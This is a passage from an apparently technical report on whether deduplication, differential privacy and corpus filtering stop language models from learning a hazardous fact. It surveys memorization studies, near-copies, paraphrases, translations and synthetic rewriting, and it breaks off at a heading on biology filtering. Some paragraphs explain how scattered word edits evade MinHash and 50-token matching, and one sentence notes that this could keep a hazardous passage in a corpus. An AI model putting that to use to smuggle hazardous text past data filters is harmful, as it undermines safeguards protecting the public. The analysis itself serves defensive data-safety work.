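A guarantee for each sequence does little against text that occurs many times, so a developer can try to remove the repeats before training. How much this helps depends on how many copies a program can find. Researchers have studied this question mostly on two open corpora, the Pile and C4. C4, which was used to train the language model T5, has 360 million web documents averaging 486 tokens each.

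### Methods for finding repeats

Hashing is the deduplication method that needs the least computing. A hash function turns a text into a short code, and identical texts produce the same code, so any document or paragraph that repeats an earlier code can be discarded. C4's creators hashed paragraphs. The creators of RealNews, a corpus of 31 million news articles, hashed only the first 100 characters of each article. Any change to the hashed text, even one comma, produces a different code. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two otherwise identical copies of a news story, one opening with a place name and the other with "(AP)". Hashing either the opening or the whole story would fail to match them.

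Exact substring removal looks for passages shared by documents that otherwise differ. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so Lee and colleagues join the whole corpus into one string and sort every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana, and the repeated "ana" appears at the start of two neighbouring entries. Identical passages in a corpus also end up next to each other, so one pass through the list finds them all. When two documents share a passage of at least 50 tokens, roughly 25 to 40 words, the program deletes it from one of them.

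MinHash compares whole documents. It starts from the set of all runs of five consecutive words in a document, which are called shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles in the two together. C4 has about 6 × 10^16 pairs of documents, so nobody can compute this for each pair. MinHash instead applies a hash function to all the shingles of a document and keeps only the smallest value. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity. Lee and colleagues kept 9,000 such values per document, in 450 groups of 20, and treated two documents as a possible match if all 20 values agreed in at least one group. For a similarity of s, the probability of that is

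1 − (1 − s^20)^450

| Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a possible match |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% |

A possible match must then pass a slower check, in which the number of edits needed to turn one document into the other must be less than a fifth of the longer document's length.

Embedding-based removal is meant to compare documents by meaning. A pretrained language model converts each document into a vector, called an embedding, so that documents with similar content get nearby vectors. The program then removes documents whose vectors are closer together than a chosen threshold. Embedding-based removal is the only one of these methods that could match two pages with no wording in common.

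### One passage on two pages

Suppose two 1,000-word web pages on different subjects both quote the same 60-word passage, which states F. Each page has 996 five-word shingles, 56 of them from the passage. Together the pages have 996 + 996 − 56 = 1,936 different shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is 56/1,936, or about 0.03. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the chance that MinHash selects this pair as a candidate match is less than one in 10^27. To reach a similarity of 0.8, the pages would have to share a block of about 890 words.

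Exact substring removal finds the passage because its 60 words come to about 80 tokens, above the 50-token minimum for a match. It deletes the passage from one page and leaves it on the other, so the group for F shrinks from two records to one. But if the author of the second page had changed a single word in the middle of the passage, the longest shared run would be only about 40 tokens, and both copies would stay.

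Small edits can also prevent MinHash from finding a match. Each isolated one-word change alters five shingles, so changing 22 scattered words on a page of 1,000 lowers its similarity to the original to 0.8. With one word in ten changed, the similarity is 0.33, and the chance of a match is about one in nine million. Such a page would pass the slower check, because 90 per cent of its words are the same, but the program runs that check only on pages that MinHash has matched. Exact substring removal also fails, because the unchanged runs are only nine words long.

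Comparing embeddings would not connect the two pages either, because an embedding describes a whole document and the pages cover different subjects. It could connect two pages that are both entirely about F, but a similarity threshold loose enough to do so reliably would probably also remove useful pages that state different facts about the same topic.

### How much of C4 repeats

Lee and colleagues ran both of their methods on C4, RealNews, LM1B and Wiki-40B. LM1B contains 30 million single sentences from the news, and Wiki-40B is a cleaned copy of Wikipedia.

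| Corpus | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in a repeated passage of 50 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The figures for C4 and RealNews count the duplicates that remained after the datasets' creators had removed others by hashing. For C4, they amount to about 11 million documents and 12 to 13 billion tokens. LM1B has few repeated passages because 90 per cent of its entries are shorter than 50 tokens. Of the documents that the near-duplicate search removed from C4, 77 per cent also contained an exact match of 50 tokens, and substring removal would have missed the other 23 per cent.

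Repetition in C4 is very uneven. Most groups of near-duplicates are pairs, about 1.8 million of them, but 280 groups have more than 5,000 members and the largest has 250,933. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations occurs 61,036 times, word for word. Under a guarantee with an epsilon of 0.1 per record, the group epsilon for that sentence would be about 6,100. Deleting all but one copy would bring it back to 0.1. This is the best result deduplication can achieve, and it is possible here because the copies are identical.

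Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 is machine-generated. In one example, two advertisements for flights differ only in the cities, dates and number of flights a week. In the news corpora, many near-duplicates are copies of one article on several sites. Pages about F would probably resemble the news articles more than the advertisements, because people copy and rewrite them. The corpus-wide percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many copies of one technical fact a corpus contains. Lee and colleagues measured how much text was repeated but did not study what kind of content it was.

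### Repetition and copying

To test how repeats affect a model, Lee and colleagues trained three language models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicates, and one on C4 without repeated passages. They then had each model write 100,000 texts with no prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to a run of at least 50 copied exactly from the training data. After one pass through the training data, such tokens made up 1.9 per cent of the text generated by the model trained on the original, 0.19 per cent after near-duplicate removal and 0.14 per cent after repeated passages were removed. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text at least as well as the model trained on the original.

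Prompting led to more copying. Given the first 32 tokens of a training document that had duplicates, the model trained on the original C4 reproduced the continuation almost exactly more than 40 per cent of the time. The other two models copied much less, but they still copied documents that had duplicates in the original corpus more often than documents that had none. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that removing the remaining memorization may require stricter deduplication.

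Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that the rate at which models regenerate a training sequence rises superlinearly with its number of copies, so doubling the copies more than doubles the rate. They concluded that duplication explains much of the success of earlier privacy attacks on language models, and that those attacks work less well after deduplication. The models had no privacy guarantee, but a superlinear rise would be compatible with the group bound.

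Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model produced its next 50 tokens exactly when given the beginning. A random sample would contain almost no highly repeated text, so they drew 1,000 sequences of each length from each of many ranges of repetition, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861 copies. The share of memorized sequences rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, so an increase from 10 copies to 100 added about as many percentage points as an increase from 100 to 1,000. Given 150-token prompts, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6 per cent of the sequences that occurred 100 times.

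The two studies measure different things, so logarithmic growth, though slower than linear, need not contradict the findings of Kandpal and colleagues. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a sequence appears in a model's output, which can keep rising for a long time. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of sequences that a model can complete when given the beginning. The prompt already helps the model considerably, and the share cannot exceed 100 per cent.

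Some of these completions don't require memorization. GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed about 6 per cent of the same test sequences, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2 mostly completed predictable text, such as number sequences and common phrases.

The number of copies is also an imperfect predictor of how easily a model completes a sequence. T5 models trained on C4 completed sequences with 138 to 158 copies more easily than sequences with 159 to 196. Carlini and colleagues read through the sequences and found that most in the first range consisted mainly of blank space.

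### Where deduplication stopped helping

Carlini and colleagues also tested Lee and colleagues' three models on sequences grouped by how often they occurred in the original C4. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained without repeated passages memorized 1.2 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for the model trained on the original. Deduplication reduced memorization for sequences with up to about 100 copies but made no difference above that. Even the models trained on deduplicated data were more likely to memorize sequences with at least 408 copies than those in any lower range.

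This seems odd, because substring removal should leave one copy of a passage whether it started with 30 or 500. Carlini and colleagues suspect the cause is the definition of a duplicate. Any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes has to define duplicates narrowly, so text just outside the definition stays in the corpus. If they are right, a passage with 500 exact copies probably also has many slightly different ones, and a search for exact matches removes only some of these. The experiment did not count the near-copies, so it could not confirm this.

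Meta's OPT models, which were trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile, provide similar but weaker evidence. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters completed a smaller share of the Pile sequences than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million. Careful deduplication could explain that result, but so could other differences between the two corpora. Carlini and colleagues couldn't determine which because they had no access to OPT's training data.

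They concluded that deduplication is worthwhile because models, at least those of this size, rarely memorize text that occurs once. They also concluded that differential privacy is "ineffective for preventing memorization of highly duplicated data".

The figures are mildly encouraging for F, because 40 pages is close to the range in which deduplication cut memorization to a third. But the figures measure memorization of exact wording, and only 12 of the 40 pages are near-duplicates of one another.

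### Ten copies with changed words

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a near-copy contributes to memorization. They generated 200 artificial texts of 100 tokens each and chose about half at random. For each chosen text, they inserted the original and nine altered versions at random places in one of 100 books. They then continued training GPT-Neo 1.3B on the books, which totaled 8.8 million tokens.

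Afterwards they tried to tell which texts had been in the training data. For each original text, they divided the trained model's error by another language model's error, since an unusually low ratio suggests the trained model had learned the text. They summarised the result as the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a text from the training data above one that was not in it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

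To compare altered copies with exact ones, the researchers repeated the experiment with one exact copy, then two, and so on, and recorded the AUC each time. If the original plus nine altered copies gave the same AUC as about seven exact copies, the nine altered copies had the same effect as about six exact ones, so each counted as about two-thirds of an exact copy.

| Tokens changed in each altered copy | AUC | Worth of one altered copy, in exact copies |
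| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

The last row corresponds to a single copy of the original, since the other nine contain none of it. A copy with ten of its hundred tokens replaced still counts for almost two-thirds of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced counts for about a fifth. Gemma, Phi and Llama models of one to three billion parameters gave similar values.

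Other kinds of change had similar effects. When Shilov and colleagues split each text into 20-token pieces and put one random token between them, each copy still counted as 0.83 of an exact one. Reversing the relative order of 10 per cent of the token pairs had a larger effect, lowering the value to 0.53.

An earlier version of the study, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), found the same pattern with lower values in another model, CroissantLLM. The AUC was 0.90 with ten exact copies, 0.87 when 4 of 100 tokens were changed in each copy, and 0.59 with a single copy. This version studied copyright traps, unique sentences that writers plant in their work to find out whether a model was trained on it. Deduplication would delete such sentences, so the aim was to find changes that prevent this without making the traps harder to detect in a trained model. When the four changes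 were spread evenly over the text, the longest run that any two copies shared was about 41 tokens, so a 50-token rule would not find them, but the AUC was still 0.86. Someone could use the same method to make a hazardous passage survive deduplication.

Paraphrases counted for much less. In the 2026 study, three language models rewrote the texts while keeping the meaning. One paraphrase was worth 0.13 of an exact copy when Llama 3 8B had written it, 0.21 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for GPT-4o. The order matches how much wording the paraphrases shared with the original. GPT-4o kept an average of 29 of the original's four-token runs, and Llama kept about 8. Copies with 15 tokens replaced by random ones, which often made the text nonsensical, were worth more than any of the paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memorization depends mostly on shared words and only slightly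 on shared meaning, but they note that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

After deduplication, one of the 12 near-duplicate pages about F remains, together with 28 paraphrases. If each paraphrase counts as 0.13 to 0.34 of a copy and these values add up, the 29 records have the same effect as 5 to 11 exact copies of the remaining page. Independently written pages would probably share even less wording with it. This estimate covers only how well a model can recite that page, not whether it has learned F.

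The AUC is also a very sensitive measure. With ten exact copies it was 0.96, yet when Shilov and colleagues gave the model the first half of each text, it reproduced the second half exactly for only 4 texts in 100. A test can therefore detect that a text was in the training data even when the model cannot reproduce it. The experiment's training data were also about 1.5 million times smaller than VaultGemma's, so ten copies made up a much larger share of them than they would in a web corpus. Shilov and colleagues chose the learning rate to produce clear memorization. The relative value of an altered copy stayed nearly the same when they varied the learning rate, so it is the more reliable result.

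### Near-copies in cleaned corpora

The 2026 study also counted near-copies in SlimPajama, an open corpus of 627 billion tokens. SlimPajama's creators had used MinHash on runs of 13 tokens and removed documents with a similarity above 0.8, which cut the original data by almost half. More than 50 million sequences of 100 tokens still occurred at least 100 times, and more than 700,000 occurred at least 1,000 times. MinHash does not remove such sequences if they are in documents that otherwise differ.

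Shilov and colleagues chose 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times and searched for similar ones, measuring similarity by the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. On average, each had about 4,000 further near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50 edits. Typical examples were Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow the same template with only the name and a few details changed. Others were passages from books and software licences with different formatting.

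They then estimated how many near-copies a 50-token rule would remove by deleting every one that shared a run of 50 tokens with the original sequence. About 2,500 near-copies per sequence remained within 20 edits of the original, and about 6,000 within 30. Each copy at these distances had more than 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy. If that ratio holds for thousands of copies as it did for ten, the 2,500 have the effect of at least 750 exact copies. At an epsilon of 0.1 per record, the group epsilon for the 2,500 is 250, far too large to guarantee anything. Such near-copies may also be why deduplication did not help the C4 models with the most repeated sequences, though nobody has made the same count for C4.

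For this test, Shilov and colleagues chose sequences that occur very often, and they don't expect a random sequence to have many near-copies. They searched only 5 per cent of the corpus and scaled up the result. The estimate for the 50-token rule ignores deletions caused by matches with other sequences, so the true number of survivors could be somewhat lower.

The earlier version of the study has comparable figures for the Pile, based on 2,000 sequences that occur between 32 and 1,024 times in the dataset without its copyrighted parts. Almost 30 per cent had at least one near-copy that differed in at most 4 of 100 tokens. For 10 per cent, there were more near-copies than exact copies. These are minimum figures, because the search only included sequences that were themselves repeated.

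Carlini and colleagues counted only exact copies in the Pile, so a sequence they listed with 32 copies may have had 64 or more, counting near-copies. Some of the memorization they attributed to exact repetition probably came from near-copies, so deleting only the exact copies would help less than their curve suggests.

Near-copies also complicate deletion after training. Shilov and colleagues warn that after a model unlearns one text, it may still retain what it learned from near-copies of that text, so unlearning methods need to act on groups of related records.

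### What corpus builders do

Most open corpora combine several of these methods. Shilov and colleagues list the practices of the better-documented ones. RefinedWeb, a large web corpus, and MADLAD-400, a multilingual one, remove both near-duplicate documents and exact repeats of passages at least 50 tokens long. Dolma removes exact copies of documents and paragraphs. The training data for GPT-3, Gopher and Pythia was searched for near-duplicate documents. Companies have since become less willing to describe their training data, so outsiders often cannot tell how many copies of a page a recent commercial model was trained on.

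A stricter limit of 20 tokens would catch many more near-copies, but it would also delete common phrases and leave gaps in the middle of documents. Lee and colleagues point out that the text crediting an author is often the same in many documents, so a program may delete the credit and keep the content. Shilov and colleagues cite results in which embedding-based removal let smaller models reach the same quality with up to 15 per cent less training. They suspect that stricter removal of similar wording would do even better, since models seem to memorize similar wording.

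The builder of a corpus also has to decide which documents to compare. FineWeb, a large open corpus, combines many successive web crawls, and its builders removed duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls. A page that stays online can therefore enter the corpus once for every crawl that includes it. Suppose that all 40 pages about F stay online through ten crawls. Deduplication reduces them to 29 in each crawl, but the corpus then has 290 records about F, more than seven times as many as one crawl had before deduplication. The repeats across crawls are often exact copies, which hashing would find with little computation.

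A developer worried about one hazardous fact does not need to clean the whole corpus to the same standard. Shilov and colleagues' search for near-copies of a few hundred sequences took 96 hours on 80 processors for 5 per cent of SlimPajama. Searching all of it would take about four days on 1,600 processors, which is a small expense compared with training a large model. If the developer started from the pages about F it already knew, such a search would find versions with up to half their tokens changed, but it would miss any page whose author explained F independently.

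## Facts repeated in different words

A search that starts from known wording misses pages that explain F independently, and those pages may contribute most to what a model learns. A model reproduces a text if it can continue a passage from its beginning. It has learned a fact if it can also answer a question that shares no wording with the passage. The extraction tests on VaultGemma and the experiments with altered copies measured only reproduction, to which a paraphrase contributes a fraction as much as an exact copy. When a model learns a fact, exact copies contribute much less than they do to reproduction, and varied wording contributes much more.

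### Reciting a biography without knowing it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated the two abilities using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences and gave a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked the same questions about the other half.

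With one biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail more than 99 per cent of the time, but they still answered very few questions about the second group. Varying the text helped, while using a larger model and making up to 1,350 passes through the text did not.

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Questions answered correctly |
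| --- | --- |
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested what a model could predict at each point in a biography. A model trained on one version per person could predict the employer only just before it appeared in the text. It had stored the employer as the continuation of everything before it, so it could not answer a question that gave only the person's name. When trained on five reworded and shuffled versions, the model could predict all six details as soon as it had read the name.

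If the biographies are a good guide, deduplication removes the near-duplicate pages, which contribute least to knowledge of F, and keeps the 28 paraphrases, which contribute most.

A model can also learn to retrieve facts that occur in only one wording. When some of the invented people had biographies in several wordings, accuracy also rose for people who had only one biography. When the training text included questions and answers about half of the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, who had one biography each. Web corpora contain plenty of varied text and many pages of questions and answers, so a model trained on them can probably retrieve some facts that appear in only one wording.

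### Counting documents about a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) looked for the same relationship in real corpora in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, a separate paper from Kandpal's study of duplicated sequences. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, whatever the wording. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then compared the counts with the accuracy of models trained on the same corpora. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when the corpus contained about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 per cent when it contained 10,000.

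On a second dataset, people who could read the relevant article did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that rare questions are not simply harder.

They also deleted documents and retrained, which is how a developer would produce the reference model for a deletion request. They picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, removed every relevant document from C4, and trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the original model could not answer most of those. Deleting a whole group of relevant documents therefore does remove knowledge, but here it meant deleting about 30 per cent of the corpus for a few hundred questions.

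The number of documents needed was high partly because the count included many that were little help. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matched documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. The 29 pages that remain after deduplication all state F, so they correspond to perhaps 90 documents counted this way. Linear interpolation between BLOOM's two figures, on a logarithmic scale, gives an accuracy of about 35 per cent for 90 documents. This is a rough estimate for a 2022 model, and accuracy in the study rose with model size.

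For most trivia questions, the Pile contains between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, and VaultGemma's training mixture is far larger than the Pile. This helps explain how VaultGemma could answer one trivia question in nine with an epsilon of 2 per sequence.

### How many exposures a fact needs

Later studies tracked what models could recall during training and found no fixed number of exposures after which a model has learned a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes models trained on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested regularly for recall. It reports recall as a curve over the number of encounters, with no cut-off, because it is unclear when a model has "learned" a fact. *LMEnt* (2025) tracks which facts a model gains and loses in each stretch of 20,000 training steps. The model kept learning and forgetting facts, and it learned the largest share in the final stretch.

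*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) offers an explanation. Each time a model is trained on a fact, the right answer becomes more likely, and the gain then fades until the fact appears again. If the appearances are too far apart, the gains don't add up. The gains faded more slowly when the model was trained on paraphrases of the fact than when it was trained on the same text each time. The study suggests that this is one reason deduplicated corpora produce better models. If so, removing duplicates of a page about F could make the model retain F longer, because paraphrases would then make up more of its training text about F.

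Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, directly controlled how often new models saw a fact. They invented 2,048 facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and had each one written up in many different documents, which they mixed into the models' training text. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions that were never in the training data. Accuracy started at chance and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of paraphrased documents. Each of the first few dozen documents therefore adds far more than each of the next thousand, so cutting a group from 1,000 paraphrases to 500 would lower accuracy only slightly.

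Nobody knows exactly how many exposures a real corpus contains. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses an index to count exact token sequences in the training data of two open model families. The paper notes that each count is a minimum because the index misses reprints with small changes. The index also misses every paraphrase.

### Thirty invented facts under DP-SGD

None of those models had a privacy guarantee. Ramesh and colleagues, whose VaultGemma scores appear above, also tested private training on 30 invented facts, such as the capital of a country called Zephyria, and controlled how often each one occurred. Each fact was one fixed sentence, which appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times in every pass through the data, with five facts at each frequency. After 15 passes, GPT-2 had been trained on each of the rarest facts 15 times and each of the most common ones 900 times.

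Ramesh and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-2, one pretrained and one randomly initialized, at six levels of noise. After training, they gave the model the start of each sentence and measured the probability it assigned to the correct ending. They considered a frequency sufficient if the average probability for the five facts at that frequency was at least 0.5.

The table gives the results for the pretrained model. The third column is the epsilon for one copy multiplied by 60, which treats each copy as a separate record.

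| Noise multiplier | Epsilon for one copy | Epsilon for 60 copies | Copies per pass needed for recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no limit | no limit | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,311 | about 79,000 | 7 or 30 |
| 0.5 | 30 | about 1,800 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 13 | about 800 | more than 60 |
| 1.0 | 6.4 | about 380 | more than 60 |

For an epsilon of 1,311, Ramesh and colleagues give the threshold as 30 copies in one sentence and 7 in another. The lower figure fits their report that the pretrained model needed fewer copies than the model that started from random parameters, which needed 30 and learned no facts at stricter settings.

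These models learned much less than the privacy bound allows. If a model would give the right answer 1 time in 1,000 with no copy of the sentence in the data, then, ignoring delta, the group bound allows k copies to raise this to one half only if kε is at least ln(500), or about 6.2. At an epsilon of 6.4, the bound allows this with a single copy, yet the model did not learn the fact from 60 copies. At an epsilon of 0.1, the bound allows it only with 63 or more copies.

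The experiment was very small, though, which probably made learning harder. With five facts at each frequency, each pass covered 580 sentences, and the average batch held 64. Ramesh and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that private fine-tuning generally needs batches of a thousand or more. Relative to the batch size, the noise at a multiplier of 1 was about 13,000 times as large as in VaultGemma's training. In a bigger run with the same epsilon, a model might learn a fact from far fewer copies than these thresholds suggest.

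The test also measured reproduction, since the model saw the same sentence every time and had to finish it. It therefore gives little evidence of how many paraphrases a privately trained model would need to know F. The cut-off of 0.5 is lenient as well, because a model that gives the right answer one time in five counts as not having learned the fact, even though a user could get that answer by asking repeatedly.

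### Facts in 200 different records

In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) repeated facts in different words. They invented creatures called Geminon and generated about 200,000 articles about them in several formats. Some facts appeared in about 200 articles and others in only one. A second corpus of the same size contained recent news, with questions whose answers appeared in at least 200 articles.

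They fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model with differential privacy on each corpus and had it generate synthetic articles. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original model on these articles and tested it with questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the four-billion-parameter model.

| Training text | Geminon facts in about 200 records | Geminon facts in one record | News facts in 200 or more records |
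| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.1 | 0.9 | 14.1 |
| Original articles | 96.4 | 5.0 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic articles, no privacy | 92.5 | 2.1 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic articles, epsilon 100 | 13.7 | 0.8 | 20.6 |
| Synthetic articles, epsilon 10 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 5.8 |

Private training blocked most facts even when 200 differently worded records stated them. A model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned privately on the original articles did only slightly better, so writing synthetic articles does not explain this result. In the news corpus, training on the synthetic text improved on no training at all only once a fact had about 600 supporting articles.

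The synthetic articles resembled the originals in style and topic but contained few of the facts. Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping is part of the cause. Names and numbers are harder for a model to predict than ordinary prose, so they tend to produce long gradients, which clipping shortens most.

### VaultGemma's mistakes

Ramesh and colleagues had only the finished VaultGemma model, so they could not vary how often each fact appeared in its training data. Besides the scientific and AI articles, they had it write its own versions of 250 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. On average, 22.0 per cent of its claims matched the originals, compared with 28.7 per cent for Gemma 2 2B and 17.6 per cent for GPT-2. On the scientific articles, VaultGemma and GPT-2 scored nearly the same, with GPT-2 slightly ahead when every topic was given equal weight.

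A privately trained model that has not learned a fact usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned another model, GPT-J, with and without privacy, and found that privacy spread its predictions over more possible next words. The privately trained version also tended to repeat the same false claims across several attempts. A tester who asks such a model about F may therefore get a fluent, consistent, false answer, and has to know F to recognise that it is false.

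Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J had already learned. The versions fine-tuned with and without privacy scored similarly on articles from its original training data. This supports the VaultGemma Team's warning that private fine-tuning does not erase what a model memorized during pretraining.

### Protection for rare facts

These results support relying on private training for rare facts. In the Geminon experiment, the privately trained model answered questions about single-record facts no better than the model without training. Even training without privacy taught the model few of these facts, so the guarantee had little learning to prevent. With a strict epsilon, 40 pages might well be too few to teach a model F.

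Developers can rely much less on differential privacy to keep a model from learning common facts. VaultGemma answers trivia questions, and the news results improve with the number of articles. Even where a model failed to learn a fact from many records, it failed because current training methods are limited, not because the guarantee required it. Liu and colleagues want those methods to improve. They believe no reasonable form of differential privacy should stop a model from recalling what hundreds of independent records state, and they publish their benchmark to measure progress towards such recall. If the methods improve, a model with the same epsilon will learn more facts from groups like the pages about F.

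### Synthetic rephrasing

Developers now paraphrase training data on purpose. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li recommended that developers use a small model to rewrite pretraining data, especially rare but important data. Recent technical reports describe this practice at very large scale.

The developers of Trinity Large, an open model, trained it on 17 trillion tokens from a mixture of 20 trillion. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), their data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing selected web documents in various styles and formats, with methods based on a 2025 system called BeyondWeb. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model that rewrote Korean web pages as encyclopedia articles and as questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways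 of writing the instructions for such rewriting and describes a dataset of 486 billion tokens built with the best combination.

Some of these methods make several versions of each page. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrites each document a chosen number of times in the style of Wikipedia, and the rewrites are mixed with the originals in the training text. Suppose a developer does this four times for each of the 29 pages about F. The group then has 145 records, and at 0.1 per record its epsilon rises from 2.9 to 14.5. The limit on how much the pages can raise the probability of an answer rises from a factor of 18 to a factor of about 2 million.

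Developers have no reason to remove the rewritten pages during deduplication, because their different wording makes them useful. Programs that match text would miss most of them anyway. The new versions may also be more harmful than the originals, because an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers states F more directly than a forum thread does, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that a model can more easily retrieve facts learned from such text.

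A developer does at least know where the rewritten pages came from. If the generation program stores the source of each one, a request to delete a web page could also delete every version made from it. This information would also let the developer treat a page and its versions as one record during private training, limiting their combined effect. The reports cited here do not describe either practice.

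Text that a model generates from what it learned in training has no source page to trace. The A.X K1 report describes a second method, in which a teacher model generates text from what it has already learned, using prompts built from user queries and technical keywords in textbooks. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach for the next model in the series, with stronger models generating the text. If the teacher has learned F, the new corpus can contain pages about F even after the developer has deleted every web page that states it.

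### Translations

A translated page states the same fact as the original but shares almost no wording with it, so text matching does not connect the two. Translations are common in training data. Gaber and colleagues used an Arabic corpus that was machine-translated from an English one, so any page about F in the English corpus could have an Arabic counterpart. The supplier for Trinity Large generated about a trillion tokens of multilingual text with methods similar to those it used to rephrase web text.

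Gaber and colleagues measured how much an exposure in one language helps a model answer in another. They gave each invented fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each of two languages, in every combination, and fitted a straight line to estimate the gain in accuracy per exposure. An exposure in the other language raised accuracy 0.9 per cent as much as one in the language of the question in a small English–Arabic model, and 1.9 per cent as much in an English–Russian model. In a larger model, with seven billion parameters, it was 5.9 per cent. At that rate, 100 translated pages about F would help a model answer in the original language about as much as six pages in that language.

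To find the cause, the researchers trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the token numbers for each word. Almost nothing the model learned from one copy carried over to the other, although the grammar and vocabulary were identical. When they instead replaced each Arabic word in the training text with an English word, the value of a foreign exposure rose to as much as 12.6 per cent. If developers adopt such methods to improve multilingual models, translated pages will contribute more to what those models learn.

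Allen-Zhu and Li report a much larger benefit from translation than Gaber and colleagues do. Adding French versions of the biographies raised accuracy to about 40 per cent, from 9.7 per cent with one English version. They give no details, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The French text may have worked as a second wording of a biography the model had already read in English. Gaber and colleagues' facts already had many native wordings, except those with no native exposures, so a translation would have added less.

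*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, in each language it covers, recall rises with a fact's frequency. Arabic pages about a hazardous fact can therefore teach a model to answer in Arabic, and a user can translate the question and the answer. If a guarantee is to cover answers in any language, the group of records it covers has to include the translated pages, each counted as a full record.

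## Filtering hazardous biology out of a pretraining corpus

The 40 pages about F are an invented example. Counting the documents on a hazardous subject in a real corpus requires searching the corpus and flagging them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology related to biological weapons, then trained language models on the remaining documents. They wanted to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Their counts give a rough estimate of how many documents a deletion guarantee would have to cover.

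### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 scientific papers published with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, so the papers and questions are a proxy for hazardous material. The filter works in three steps.

1. A language model extracts technical terms from 15,231 of the papers and checks that each term is relevant. The researchers keep a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences are in the proxy papers, with the rest in general biology papers. This leaves 6,178 terms.
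2. A program searches every document in the corpus for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the corpus.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimates the probability that each remaining document contains proxy knowledge. The program removes the document if any part of it scores above a chosen threshold.

Unlike deduplication, which matches text, this filter selects pages by subject. Two pages that explain the same fact independently would both go to the classifier if each used two of the terms. The researchers also had a language model rewrite each proxy paper as an article, a lecture and an exam. They trained the classifier on all the versions, so the classifier does not depend on the style of a scientific paper.

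The whole process took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training a model.

### Between 6 million and 43 million documents

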